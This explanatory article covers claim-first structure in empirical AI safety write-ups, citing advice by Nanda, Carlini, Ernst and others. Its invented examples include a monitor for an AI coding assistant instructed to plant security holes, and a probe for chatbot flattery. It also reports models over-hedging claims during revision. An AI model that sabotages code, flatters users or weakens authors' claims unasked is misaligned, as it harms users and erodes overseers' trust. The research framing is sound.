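# Claim-First Structure in Write-Ups of Empirical AI Safety Research

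## What does it mean to put the claims first?

A write-up with claim-first structure states its main findings at the start, as specific claims, and everything after them explains, supports or limits them. A write-up is any document in which researchers report their work, such as a conference paper, a web forum post, a weekly progress update or a set of slides. The usual alternative is the chronological write-up, which describes the experiments in the order the researchers did them.

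Mentors in machine learning and AI safety recommend claim-first structure to the people they supervise. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. In its empirical branch, researchers train models, question them, attack them or study their internals, and record what happens. *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (Nanda, 2025) describes a typical project, which can take months, as "a mess of fun results, confusions, insights, and remaining mysteries". A machine learning paper has about nine pages of main text, plus appendices, and opens with an abstract that summarizes it in a few sentences. Researchers therefore have to leave out most of their material and decide what the reader sees first.

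### Claims, evidence and baselines

A claim is a specific statement about the world that the authors believe and that evidence could show to be false. Nanda offers some patterns: a method is the best one for a certain task by a certain measure, a simple explanation accounts for much of what a model does in a certain situation, or a technique can fail in a certain setting if certain conditions hold. Most of the work is in specifying details such as the method, the task and the conditions. "Monitoring AI systems is important" includes no such details, and no experiment is likely to show that it is false. Claims also differ in strength, from "this can happen" to "this generally happens", and stronger claims need more support.

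Evidence is an experiment or analysis that researchers offer as a reason to believe a particular claim. An experiment is evidence only for or against a specific claim. Nanda's test is whether the result would have been different if a rival explanation were true. If not, the experiment gives no reason to prefer the claim over that explanation.

A baseline is the plausible alternative method that researchers compare a result against. Nanda writes that researchers often show that a new technique gets decent results when they should show that it beats what people would otherwise use, a mistake he finds especially common in fields like his own. Decent results support the claim that the technique works at all, but they don't establish that anyone should adopt it.

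An invented example illustrates all three terms. A company uses an AI assistant to write its software and worries that the assistant might deliberately plant security holes. A research team builds a monitor, a second AI model that inspects the assistant's work and flags suspicious programs. To test it, the team instructs the assistant to sabotage some programs and write others honestly. The monitor flags 88% of the sabotaged programs when it can read both the code and the reasoning the assistant wrote while producing it.

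Catching 88 of every 100 sabotaged programs means little without two other figures. The team needs the rate of false alarms on honest programs, because a monitor that flagged every program would catch all 100. It also needs a baseline, which is how many sabotaged programs the same monitor flags when it sees only the code. If the baseline is 61, the written reasoning helps a good deal, but if it is 87, the result is evidence that the reasoning adds almost nothing.

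### One finding written three ways

The team could open its write-up in any of these ways:

- As a topic: "We study whether an AI coding assistant's written reasoning helps a monitor to detect sabotage."
- As a history: "We first trained a small classifier on the code, which did poorly. After we fixed an error in our labels it improved somewhat. We then tried a language model as the monitor, and finally gave it the assistant's reasoning as well, which worked much better."
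- As a claim: "A monitor with access to an AI coding assistant's written reasoning flags 88% of sabotaged programs. With the code alone it flags 61%. In both cases it raises false alarms on 5% of honest programs."

The topic version would be equally true if the experiment had failed, so it gives a reader nothing to disagree with. The history contains a finding, but the finding has no number and comes last, after a classifier that the team abandoned and a labelling error that no longer matters. The claim version is no longer than the history, and even a reader who stops there knows what the team found, how large the effect was, and what to check if they doubt it.

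Advice on computer science writing has long distinguished between stating a topic and stating a claim. In *How to write a technical paper or a research paper* (2005, last updated 2024), Ernst says he finds it irritating when an abstract contains only "We evaluated the relationship between baldness and beekeeping" and the result appears pages later. He would rather read "Male beekeepers are 25% more likely to be bald (p=.04)" and that the study found no statistically significant correlation for female beekeepers. He adds that the author of a technical paper should give away the punchline, because the paper is not a joke or a mystery novel.

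Ernst's improved sentence also lets a careful reader doubt the beekeeping result after reading only the abstract. With the topic version, those doubts would not arise until several pages later. The figure p=.04 means that if beekeeping and baldness were unrelated, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about 4% of the time. Many fields accept anything below 5%, but Nanda does not, and warns that in statistics-heavy fields such as the social sciences, findings between 1% and 5% usually fail to replicate. The sentence also doesn't name its baseline, which is presumably men who don't keep bees.

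Ernst applies the same rule to each section and paragraph, which should make its point and then support it. The rule concerns the order of the write-up, so he does not ask researchers to know the answer before they begin. A team that found its result by accident in the last week can still open with it. Whether researchers should also draft their claims before the experiments are finished is a separate question, and doing so has its own risks.

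Advisers differ on how many claims a paper should make. Nanda allows one to three, provided they share a theme. Carlini (2026), in *How to win a best paper award*, says a paper should have exactly one idea, because a reader who gets several will remember none. They disagree less than these limits suggest, because Carlini lets authors support their idea with many experiments and add extensions to it, and Nanda thinks a single important claim with strong enough evidence can carry a great paper. Both would reject the topic version above. Carlini writes that "we consider problem X" is far less useful in an abstract than stating the result, and he notes that the abstracts of all his favourite papers contain at least one specific number.

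### Two meanings of "narrative"

Nanda calls the core of a paper its narrative, by which he means a short argument made up of one to three linked claims, the evidence for them, and the reason a reader should care. The word can mislead, because "narrative" usually means an account of events in order, and a student who hears that a paper needs one might reasonably write a history of the project.

Nanda's own work on "grokking" shows the difference. Grokking is a pattern in which a small neural network first memorises its training examples and then, much later, rather suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly. Nanda reduces his paper on it to two claims: his team fully worked out the algorithm inside one tiny network trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock), and the machinery for that algorithm formed gradually, well before the sudden improvement. The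 evidence for the first claim came from analysing the network's internals and intervening on them. The evidence for the second came from measures that tracked the machinery as it grew, and that moved long before the network's answers improved. The reason to care was that grokking had surprised many people and turned out to be rather different from what they thought. The narrative leaves out which idea came to the team first and what they tried that failed. Nanda concedes that the work was more like two papers with a common theme.

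Ernst uses "narrative" in its everyday sense and tells authors not to write "a chronological narrative of all the things that you tried". The two guides give the same advice on this point, though someone reading them quickly could think they disagree. Gould avoids this confusion in *Guidelines for Writing Good Computer Science Papers in a Page*. In a parenthetical remark, he tells authors to start telling their story and adds that he does not mean a chronology of what they did.

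Carlini treats the introduction as a story that takes the reader from what they currently believe to the point where the contribution makes sense. The events in that story are changes in the reader's mind, and they need not match anything that happened in the laboratory.

### Who gives the advice, and on what experience

Nanda published his guide in May 2025 and based it on supervising more than twenty papers, mostly in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a network produces its outputs by studying its internals. He expects much of the advice to apply to the rest of machine learning and some of it to other fields, but finds it hard to say how much. He calls the guide opinionated, expects many researchers to disagree strongly with parts of it, and says in a footnote that he does not always follow it.

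Carlini, a machine learning security researcher, has won several best paper awards, which he attributes largely to luck. In his March 2026 essay, he cautions that other fields may differ from his and says that writing is the topic he feels least qualified to cover. He had to take remedial writing classes in his first year at university, but he thinks that having been bad at writing and improved gives him an advantage in teaching it.

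In an earlier guide, *How to Write ML Papers*, Farquhar (2024) tells authors to state what they have achieved in the first sentence of the abstract and give the evidence later, including their most remarkable number. His advice is for papers with a large empirical part, not pure theory, and he acknowledges that there are many good ways to write a paper. Perez (2024), in another earlier guide, *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, writes as a supervisor of experimental work on aligning language models, which means getting them to behave as their developers intend. He excludes interpretability, Nanda's speciality, so his guide and Nanda's cover related topics with little overlap.

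Perez supports claim-first writing less directly than the others do. Most of his post is about how to run experiments quickly. In his list of what makes a strong collaborator, he gives 70% of the weight to getting ideas to work and 5% to communicating them clearly. The writing guide he requires for every paper he mainly supervises is, by his description, mostly tips on style and clarity. He comes closest to the subject when he discusses the weekly meeting between researcher and supervisor. He wants collaborators to produce more results than they can present in an hour, so that they must pick out those that matter most for the next decision.

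These advisers are also not independent of one another. Farquhar thanks Nanda for comments on his draft. Max Andriushchenko, posting as max-andr (2026), condensed advice from Nanda, Perez and two other researchers into an instruction file for AI agents, *Comprehensive ML Paper Writing Guide*. MAIA, a student group for AI alignment at MIT, lists Nanda's guide among its course's recommended readings. A newcomer may therefore read the same few sentences in several places and mistake the repetition for independent agreement. Ernst's advice carries some extra weight because he was giving the core of it to computer scientists two decades ago, when AI safety was barely a field. But he too was drawing on experience, and none of these guides reports a test of whether readers do better with claim-first write-ups.

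### What is particular to AI safety

Conferences review papers and set their length and format. But researchers post much safety research on sites such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where nobody edits or referees a post before it appears and readers criticize it afterwards in the comments. Perez published his tips on the Alignment Forum, and Nanda says he finds academic papers frustrating to write and much prefers blog posts.

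Nanda also tells safety researchers to care more about earning their colleagues' respect with solid research than about having papers accepted, partly because he has a low opinion of peer review. He points to a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, gave some papers to two separate sets of reviewers and compared their decisions, with results he finds discouraging. He expects competent researchers to see through oversold work and to think better of work that admits its limitations early. If he is right, an opening claim has to hold up when a specialist looks for flaws in it.

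He acknowledges that not everyone is in a position to take this attitude. A first-author paper at a top conference can really help someone early in their career, especially the first one or two. He tells the researchers he mentors to spend most of a project doing the best science they can and to tailor the paper to reviewers near the end. Before posting the paper online, they can undo any of those changes that made the work noticeably worse.

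Publishing without editors also means nobody stops an author from posting the project in the order it happened, and the raw material tends to be in that order already. Perez recommends keeping a running document during experiments and adding plots and observations as results come in. This log suits the researcher and supervisor, who know the background. Perez suggests that a detailed log may need a cleaned-up version before other people read it, and on a forum that step is up to the author.

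## Why do chronological and back-loaded write-ups fail their readers?

Junior researchers often give a supervisor a draft section with five to ten figures and many paragraphs of seemingly unconnected ideas. The supervisor can't find the point and asks what the author is trying to say. Some authors don't know yet, but many immediately give a clear answer in a sentence or two that appears nowhere in the draft. The usual advice is to put that answer in a prominent place and cut or move whatever distracts from it.

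A back-loaded write-up keeps its main finding until near the end. It is often chronological, but it doesn't have to be. The economist Cochrane (2005), in *Writing Tips for Ph. D. Students*, describes the usual version in his field, in which a long motivation, a long literature review, a big model that the author then ignores, descriptive statistics and preliminary results all come before the main estimates in Table 12. He compares this order to a joke or a mystery novel. He wants students to write like newspaper reporters, who put the most important part first and fill in the background for readers who keep going. He says the vast majority of doctoral students' papers do the opposite, as do most workshop talks, where the audience learns the contribution in the last five minutes. In his slides *Writing* (2022), he still warned against papers whose actual results arrive on page 50.

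### Most readers stop early

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez considers reading papers generally less valuable than running one's own experiments. For a paper outside one's direct area, he advises reading only until the main idea is clear, which means the title, the abstract, the first figure, and perhaps the introduction if poor writing has left the idea unclear. He usually stops there. He recommends fully reading papers directly on one's own research, perhaps including the appendix, but says such papers are rare.

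Carlini urges researchers to read as much of the literature as they can, but he reads most papers lightly. He usually wants to know only whether a paper is useful and what new thing makes it so. A good paper answers both questions in one sentence, and he looks for that sentence. If a paper bears on his own work, he reads the parts he needs, such as a proof technique or an experimental setup. He reads only a few papers a month from start to finish, closely enough that he could reproduce the work without looking back at the paper.

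A chronological write-up suits only that last kind of reading. The invented team's monitor caught 88% of sabotaged programs with the assistant's written reasoning and 61% without it. If the team reports its work in the order it happened, someone who follows Perez's advice learns about an abandoned classifier and stops reading. Someone looking for Carlini's one sentence has to go through the whole document to find it.

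Surveys of researchers in other sciences partly support these accounts. *How, and why, science and health researchers read scientific (IMRAD) papers* (Shiely, Gallagher and Millar, 2024) analysed answers from 139 researchers, nearly all in Europe, and 98.6% said they read the abstract first. When asked where they stop reading, 42 of 149 named the abstract, and all of them gave lack of relevance as the reason. These readers may lose nothing by stopping at the abstract of an irrelevant paper, but they can only judge relevance well if the abstract contains the finding. The sample is small and self-selected (the invitation went to mailing lists with thousands of subscribers), and people don't always read the way they say they do.

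In *Perceptions of scientific research literature and strategies for reading papers*, Hubbard and Dunbar (2017) surveyed students and researchers in the biological sciences at Cambridge, asking them to rank the sections of a paper by their importance for understanding it. Undergraduates ranked the abstract first. Researchers from PhD students upwards ranked the figures and tables first, and the abstract mattered less to them the more senior they were. The two surveys asked different questions, so a professor may well choose papers by their abstracts and then judge them by their figures. Neither survey tested whether readers would do better with a different order, which would take a controlled experiment.

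### Counting reader-minutes

Nanda, in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, tells authors to spend about the same amount of time on the abstract, the introduction, the figures, and everything else. He says he is only half joking. His reason is that each of the four gets about the same total attention, which he measures as the number of readers multiplied by the time each one spends. Invented numbers show how this could be true:

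| Part | Readers | Minutes each | Reader-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Introduction | 200 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Figures | 250 | 4 | 1,000 |
| Everything else | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |

A team with 80 hours for writing would then spend 20 on an abstract of perhaps 200 words and 20 on all the remaining text, including the appendices. In a footnote, Nanda adds the title as a fifth part, though he hasn't worked out how to spend 20% of his time on it.

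The four totals match only because the table uses convenient numbers. In *How to write a great research paper*, Peyton Jones (2015) estimates, without data, that 1,000 people read a conference paper's title, 100 read the abstract, 100 read the introduction, and three read the five pages of detail. With the table's minutes per reader, the abstract gets 100 reader-minutes, the introduction 500, and the details 150. On these figures, the introduction deserves the most work by a wide margin.

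Few readers reach the later pages in either set of numbers. In the table, 2% of those who read the abstract go on to the full text, and in Peyton Jones's version 3% reach the details. Carlini guesses that one person reads a paper's content for every hundred who read its title. If the monitor team leaves its result for page eight, about 20 of the 1,000 readers will learn it from the text, by the table's numbers. Some others may pick it up from a figure, but most will know only that the team studied monitors.

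The calculation also counts every minute as equally valuable, which is doubtful. The few people who read everything include those who will repeat the work, build on it or find the mistake in it. Carlini says he could not have persuaded researchers to change how they study membership inference (working out whether a particular example was in a model's training data) without first reading everything they had written.

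Not all readers skip the technical parts. In *Ten simple rules for structuring papers*, Mensh and Kording (2017) tell authors to budget their time by readership and say that people read the methods section least. But in the survey by Shiely and colleagues, 31 of 146 respondents went to the methods straight after the abstract, often to see whether they could trust the study. Health researchers may be unusual in this, but their answers are a reason to treat Nanda's rule as advice about polishing prose, not as permission to be vague about the experiments. Nanda himself wants the experiments described in full technical detail.

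### Details mean little without the claim

Even a patient reader has trouble with a write-up that states its point late. Ernst explains that readers who already know the point can better see which evidence matters and why. Someone who reads that the monitor team found and fixed an error in its labels, but doesn't yet know the claim, can't tell whether the error threatens the main result and has to remember it in case it matters later. A reader who already knows the result is 88% against 61% can immediately ask whether the wrong labels went into either figure.

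Chronological order can also mislead. Ernst notes that readers assume an author believes or recommends whatever the author writes, unless a clear warning says otherwise. Someone who reads about the small classifier on page one will reasonably take it for the team's proposal. They may spend several minutes working out how it functions and what is wrong with it before learning that the team dropped it. Ernst calls this leading the reader down the garden path, and tells authors to describe the successful approach first and any failures briefly afterwards.

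Cochrane adds that readers want above all to understand the basic point and won't start criticising it until they do. An author who begins by defending a method against its rivals is therefore answering objections that readers haven't formed yet. Cochrane's rule is that only what readers need to understand the main result should come before it. Under this rule, the monitor team can explain what a monitor does before giving its result, but the history of the labels has to come later. Peyton Jones moves the review of earlier work to the end for a similar reason. At the start, it compares technical options for a problem that readers don't yet understand, and it delays the idea they came for.

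### Authors forget what readers don't know

Nanda uses the phrase "illusion of transparency" for an author's mistaken sense that the work is obvious. After months on a project, the author knows what kind of paper it is, what the terms mean and why each experiment was worth running. A new reader knows none of this and may start with the wrong expectations. Mensh and Kording conclude that the author, as the world's leading expert on the work, is the person least able to judge how it reads to a newcomer.

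The monitor team, for example, told the assistant to sabotage some of the programs. The team has known this for so long that it might mention it only once, in the middle of a paragraph on page five. A reader who misses that sentence could conclude that the assistant sabotaged its user's software on its own initiative, which would be a far more alarming finding.

The problem affects short internal updates as much as papers. Perez supervises many projects and often forgets the specifics of the experiment he last discussed with a collaborator. If a message leaves out one or two details of how the collaborator ran an experiment, he often can't interpret the result. He then has to ask, and may not see the answer for another twelve hours or more.

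Chronological order makes it harder for authors to notice that a draft is unclear. They already know how the project ended, so every step seems to lead somewhere. Only someone who doesn't know the ending can report where the draft becomes hard to follow, and each person can do this only once. Peyton Jones therefore tells authors to use their first-time readers carefully, and to ask them where they got lost rather than for spelling corrections.

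Stating the claim first doesn't remove the illusion, because a claim full of unexplained terms is as hard to understand as a chronological account. Mensh and Kording think the most common mistake in abstracts is to discuss results before the reader is ready to understand them, and they worry that readers will be sceptical of a result presented without context. Their default order is context, then content, then conclusion. Cochrane wants much less context and calls the customary opening about a topic's importance "clearing your throat". But they differ only over how much must come before the result. Mensh and Kording also expect the title and abstract to reveal the finding quickly, and they say readers don't care about the chronological path that led to it.

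An author can also cut too much, and how much to keep is a matter of judgement. If readers don't understand the main claim, or keep asking an obvious question that the text doesn't answer, some of the deleted context should go back in. Likewise, a chart that one sentence could completely replace probably shows too little data to support anything.

### Readers keep only a few sentences

Nanda thinks readers rarely take away more than a few sentences from a paper. If he is right, an author can only influence which parts they remember. He warns that when authors don't choose what to play down, readers will still lose something, and it may be the most important thing in the paper. Readers of the monitor team's history may remember the labelling error or the abandoned classifier instead of the result.

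Mensh and Kording say readers should still be able to describe a paper's main contribution to a colleague a year later. They note that people can hold only a few items in mind at once, and that they remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. A listener who sits through a whole talk may therefore remember a result saved for last, but a paper's ending doesn't help readers who stop before reaching it, and judging by the numbers above, most do.

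Nanda recommends repeating a complex idea in varied ways so that readers remember it, and says writers shouldn't worry about spoiling the paper. Cochrane dislikes repetition but still allows the findings to appear once each in the abstract, introduction and body. Skimmers may see only one of these sections.

### Why authors write this way anyway

Researchers remember a project in the order they did it, which is also the order of their notes. Mensh and Kording observe that scientists spend most of their working lives running experiments, reading and combining ideas, and naturally want to record those efforts as they happened. It can also feel natural to explain something in the order they came to understand it, but readers can follow the answer without repeating the researchers' mistakes.

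Writers also tend to feel that the work that took the most effort deserves the most space. If the monitor team spent three weeks on the labelling error and one night on the experiment that settled the question, the error will tend to get two pages and the experiment a paragraph. Ernst calls this a common mistake. He says that most of a researcher's work never appears in any paper, and that its purpose is to make possible the small part worth writing about. Peyton Jones concedes that an author's route to an idea may be "soaked with your blood" but says this does not interest the reader. Cochrane tells students to save the story of their search for their memoirs.

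Some of what authors cut is useful to certain readers, such as people about to attempt the same experiment. Nanda regrets that researchers so often throw away their practical knowledge of what went wrong and how they fixed it. He likes to put it in the first appendix or a separate blog post, where it doesn't delay readers who came for the result.

Cochrane also believes that much bad writing comes from authors trying to avoid responsibility for what they are saying, and he sees putting the literature first and one's own idea last as one symptom. If the monitor team's numbers first appear on page eight, fewer people will see them, so fewer will challenge them.

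## How does a finished project become a few claims, each tied to evidence?

After months on a project, a researcher has dozens of plots and a long log, and remembers all of it. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda treats reducing this to a few claims, which he calls compression, as a separate job to do before writing any prose. He finds it subtle and difficult, and thinks experience is probably the best way to learn it. He also suggests practising on a familiar paper by other people, writing down its narrative and asking where the case is strong and where it is weak.

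### Compressing the project

The researcher starts by listing what they have learned, which is harder than listing what they did but much more useful. For the invented monitor team, "the assistant's written reasoning helps a monitor catch sabotage" belongs on this list, while "we tried a small classifier" belongs in the log. The researcher then reviews the list, ideally with someone else. For each item, they ask how comfortable they would be defending the claim that they have meaningful, positive evidence for it, why others might care about it, and whether it was hard to get.

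Next the researcher describes the project to someone out loud. Nanda suggests asking the listener what was most interesting, or having them repeat the work back. He also suggests planning a talk, or giving the research notes to a language model and asking for a summary. After each attempt, the researcher looks for what is missing, unnecessary or misleading. A listener's retelling is probably the most useful of these, since it shows which point the listener remembered.

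The researcher can now write down one to three claims, a brief reason why each matters, and the one to three key experiments that provide most of the evidence for each claim. Nanda would rather have one result that is hard to deny than several mediocre ones. If there are several, he wants them to differ in kind, since near-copies of an experiment add little to the first. He judges how different they are by how well someone who knew the result of one experiment could predict the result of the next.

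The last step is to look for flaws in the result by asking whether the experiments support the claims, whether someone could misread them, and whether the evidence could be true and the claim false, and if so, how. Nanda ran into this last problem in a project on small networks. Before the key evidence came in, he had worked out which algorithm he thought a network would use. The evidence fitted, and he felt very confident, but later researchers found that the network was doing something else that involved the same branch of mathematics.

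The author expands the bullet points only after this, first into an outline of the introduction, then into an outline of the whole paper, and finally into prose. Nanda says he can comment on a bullet-point narrative far faster than on eight pages of dense text. He typically tells people to switch to writing a month before a deadline. By then the researcher usually knows which kind of evidence is most convincing, and a month may leave time to run a more decisive version of an early experiment. He also wants authors to check all the experiments worth mentioning, or at least three quarters of them, before they start writing, and to re-implement the critical ones in a different way if they can.

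### A worked example

In this invented example, a team wants to detect when a chatbot flatters its user, such as by praising a bad business plan. The team trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the chatbot's activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer). As a baseline, the team asks a second language model whether each of the same answers is flattering. Half the answers in every test set are flattering, so guessing would score 50%.

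| Test answers | Probe | Language-model judge | Gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 on the topics used in training | 82% | 79% | Probe ahead by 3 points | 1.7 |
| 1,000 on new topics | 61% | 78% | Judge ahead by 17 points | 8.4 |

The team's first headline is "Probes detect flattery with 82% accuracy". A colleague listens to the whole story, asks how the probe does on topics it hasn't seen, and then summarizes the project better than the team did, saying "so I should just use the judge".

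The last column of the table supports her. A standard error measures how much a result would typically vary by chance if the team drew a new sample. For two accuracies p and q, each measured on n separate answers, the standard error of the gap is √(p(1−p)/n + q(1−q)/n). On the familiar topics, this is √(0.82 × 0.18/1,000 + 0.79 × 0.21/1,000), or about 1.8 percentage points. The probe's lead of 3 points is therefore about 1.7 standard errors, which chance alone could fairly easily produce. On the new topics, the gap is 17 points, with a standard error of about 2 points.

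This formula assumes the two methods marked different answers, but they marked the same ones. A better calculation uses only the answers on which they disagree. If the probe alone is right on 100 of the familiar answers and the judge alone is right on 70, the gap rises to 2.3 standard errors, which is somewhat stronger evidence for the probe but still weak. On the new topics, the judge leads by about 7 standard errors even under the pattern of disagreements that is worst for it. The headline therefore changes from "probes detect flattery" to "probes fail on new topics where a simple judge does not".

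Test set size matters a great deal when the gap is small. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) estimates how likely it is that a method reported as better is actually no better, and finds that test sets in its field are often too small to support strong claims of superiority. The median test set in classification studies had 500 images. By the simple formula above, a 3-point gap on 1,000 answers leaves nearly a 5% chance that the probe is really no better than the judge on familiar topics. With 500 answers, the chance would be about 12%.

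Then the team asks how its numbers could be right and the new headline wrong, and finds several ways:

- The probe's scores might all shift upwards on new topics. It would then call too many answers flattering while still ranking flattering answers above honest ones, and a new cut-off would repair it. The team sets a new cut-off using a few hundred separate answers, and accuracy recovers only to 66%.
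- The labels might favour the judge. If a language model decided which answers count as flattering, a second language model could agree with it for reasons that have nothing to do with flattery. The team has people label 200 random answers, and the judge's score hardly moves.
- The team might have trained an unlucky probe. Repeated training runs can produce models that do equally well on familiar data and differ elsewhere. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) finds that taking this into account drastically raises the estimated chance of false claims in medical imaging. The team retrains the probe five times, and its accuracy on new topics ranges from 58% to 64%.
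- The team tested one kind of probe on one chatbot. It has no time to test others, so it has to change the wording.

### How strong should a claim be?

Nanda distinguishes five strengths of claim. The table applies them to the probe project.

| Strength | What the author says | Evidence it needs | In the probe project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | This happens at least once | One trustworthy example | "We found a flattery probe that fails on new topics" |
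| Systematic | This generally happens | Many varied cases, which the author did not pick for their results | "Flattery probes generally fail on new topics" |
| Hedged | There is compelling, suggestive or tentative evidence for this | Enough to justify the adjective | "We find suggestive evidence that probes learn the topic instead of the flattery" |
| Narrow | This is the best method for these situations and this goal | Strong baselines, tested in those situations | "For flattery on unfamiliar topics, a judge is more accurate than our probe" |
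| Guarantee | This always happens | A proof, or a check of every case | "No probe can detect flattery on new topics" |

The wording of a claim determines most of the evidence listed in the third column. An existence proof needs only one case, even one the author went looking for. Nanda's example is a paper on how a language model works out who receives something in a sentence, which provided an existence proof of self-repair (when researchers disable one component, others partly make up for the loss). That one case would be poor support for the claim that models generally repair themselves. Nanda includes guarantees only for completeness, and says he has never seen a convincing one in deep learning.

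The five differ in more than one way. "Suggestive" describes how certain the claim is, while "on unfamiliar topics" describes where it applies. A vague hedge can't replace a statement of scope. "Probes may sometimes fail" is safer than the team's headline but less informative, and it was just as true before the project began. The team has strong evidence about one probe, so it can report that probe's failure with numbers and without hedging, and hedge only its explanation of the failure.

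Stronger claims are more interesting, and sometimes a little more work is enough to support one. Carlini has several times spent extra hours turning a "sometimes" into a "usually". For the probe team, that would mean repeating the test on several more chatbots.

Authors who revise with an AI system should check that it hasn't changed the strength of their claims. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT, so that the paragraphs would hold up under peer review. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the claims and retracted another 8%. When asked only to polish, the models added no unsupported qualifications. In one case, a paper's own readability scores confirmed that one set of summaries simplified more than another, but the model replaced this finding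 with a statement that the comparison didn't establish it. Many of the retractions were justified, but most of the added qualifications that the researchers checked gave a careful reader no new information. Four PhD students found the cautious versions harder to read, though that is too few to say much about readers in general.

### The claim-evidence table

The team can record its claims in a claim-evidence table, which lists each claim with its key experiments, figure and known weaknesses.

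| Claim | Key experiments | Figure | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our flattery probe falls from 82% accuracy on its training topics to 61% on new ones | The probe on 1,000 answers of each kind; the same test with a new cut-off (66%) | Figure 1, probe bars | One chatbot and one kind of probe; a wider range of training topics might help |
| On the new topics, a language-model judge reaches 78% | The judge on the same 2,000 answers; a check against 200 human labels | Figure 1, judge bars | The judge costs more per answer; we tried only one judge |

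Writing the table reveals gaps that can be hard to see in prose. A claim with nothing in the second column is an opinion. If an experiment appears in no row, either the team forgot to make the claim it supports or the experiment belongs in an appendix. The last column provides most of the limitations section and helps the team choose the next experiment. In this example, the obvious choice is to train the probe on more topics, because many readers will wonder whether that solves the problem.

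The 82% stays in the table but is no longer the headline. Readers need it to see that the probe works on familiar topics, which rules out the simpler explanation that the team built a bad probe.

The appendix holds everything that a specialist might want but that no claim depends on: the comparison of probes at different layers of the network, the judge's full prompt, the five retraining runs, the list of topics and some randomly chosen answers. Nanda describes the main text as a highlights reel from a much longer paper, and says authors needn't polish the rest. Farquhar similarly says that when a method evolved through many choices, the main text should present the final choice and an appendix should give the comparison that justified it.

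An appendix can also hide important results. The team could have kept its first headline, reported 82% against 79% in the main text, and put the 61% in Appendix D. Every sentence in that paper would be true, but most readers would get the wrong idea of whether to use the probe. A result that changes what the claim means has to appear beside the claim, even if it is awkward.

### A real case: the grokking paper

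Nanda's breakdown of his grokking paper shows the same method applied to real research. The paper made two claims, one about the algorithm a tiny network uses and one about how gradually the circuit for it formed.

Nanda notes that the claim about the algorithm is general but concerns one specific model. The word "fully" is ambitious, and the team could defend it because the network was tiny. The team also used two kinds of evidence, analysis and intervention. Intervention can catch errors that analysis alone might miss, because a network can contain a tidy pattern that it never uses.

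The claim about gradual formation depends on the other one, because the team had to know what to look for before they could track the machinery as it formed. This is a good reason to put both claims in the same paper.

Each claim also needed its own explanation. Few readers knew what it meant to reverse-engineer a network, and there were no standard methods, so the authors had to argue that their kind of evidence was believable before they could use it. For the claim about gradual formation, they had to explain grokking to newcomers without boring those who knew it. Nanda says that a good diagram of the algorithm was critical. He admits that the breakdown is somewhat stylised for teaching, so it shows how the finished argument fits together but probably makes the process of finding it look neater than it was.

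### One idea, three claims or four contributions

Nanda allows a paper one to three claims, but Carlini allows only one idea, so he might have asked for two papers. Farquhar wants the introduction to list two to four contributions, each at most one line long in a single-column layout or two lines in a double-column one.

They differ partly because they count different things. A contribution can be a dataset, a method or a piece of software, none of which is true or false. The probe team could offer Farquhar three contributions: a labelled set of flattering answers, the finding that the probe fails on new topics, and the finding that a judge does not fail on them. Nanda would count only the two findings, as claims. Carlini might see one idea, that the probe learned its training topics, with the judge as a baseline showing that the task was possible.

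Each rule is meant to prevent a different mistake. Carlini wants readers to remember the paper. He thinks a paper that is hard to name is probably trying to do more than one thing, and he tells authors to fix the paper before the title. Nanda wants to avoid a collection of unconnected findings, so he cares more about a common theme than about the exact number. Farquhar limits length to keep authors from turning a list of contributions into a second introduction.

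Carlini wants a paper to be the "maximal" version of its idea, with no obvious improvement left undone, so his rule is not a call for small papers. But he warns against running every experiment related to the idea, because readers then forget why they are reading about any of them. For the probe team, training on more topics is an obvious improvement, while testing whether the probe also detects sarcasm belongs in a different paper.

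None of the three gives evidence for his number. A team can follow all of them by choosing one main claim and using the others to support it. A second claim that would still hold if the main one were false may belong in another paper.

### Reporting each experiment

Once the claims are fixed, they determine the order of the results. Farquhar usually gives each experiment its own subsection, but when the experiments cluster around specific claims, he gives each claim its own section. Either way, the section opens with the main insight that the reader should take from the results. He then wants four things from the account of every experiment, and the probe team could answer them like this:

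1. What does the experiment show, and which claim does it support? "The probe does not carry over to new topics. This supports our first claim."
2. How does that claim bear on the paper's main contribution? "Anyone who uses such a probe on a real chatbot will meet topics that it has never seen."
3. What was the setting? "We trained the probe on 5,000 labelled answers about ten topics, then tested it on 1,000 answers about ten others." An expert should know roughly how to implement the experiment from this, and an appendix should give the details with what Farquhar calls "obnoxious precision".
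4. Where exactly in the figure should the reader look? "In Figure 1, compare the two dark bars. The left one, for familiar topics, stands at 82% and the right one at 61%."

Authors tend to skip the last item and write that "Figure 1 demonstrates the limitations of our probe", which leaves the reader to work out how. Farquhar wants them to describe the actual lines and points. He also tells them to double and triple check that the description is true, because he very often reviews papers whose text clearly misdescribes their graphs.

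*FactReview* (2026), which presents a system that checks papers partly by running their code, includes an example of this kind of mistake. A paper on generating 3D city scenes credited most of its image quality to a language model specialised in urban scenes. But the paper's own ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time to see how much each matters, contradicted that claim. Removing the language model increased image error by 4.49 points, while removing a step that improves textures increased it by 15.38. Filling in a claim-evidence table would have meant copying those two numbers next to the claim.

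### What conferences and journals ask

The large machine learning venues have turned parts of this advice into rules. NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they omit its checklist. In its *Paper Checklist Guidelines*, the first item is whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's contributions and scope. Claims should be only as general as the authors can expect the results to be. Authors may mention a larger goal as motivation if they make clear that the paper does not reach it. NeurIPS used the same wording when it introduced the checklist in 2021.

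NeurIPS also asks authors to consider the scope of their claims, for example if they tested on only a few datasets or ran the experiment only a few times, and it instructs reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations. Authors should also give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for the experiments that support the main claims. The probe team would therefore have to identify those experiments, and a claim-evidence table already records them.

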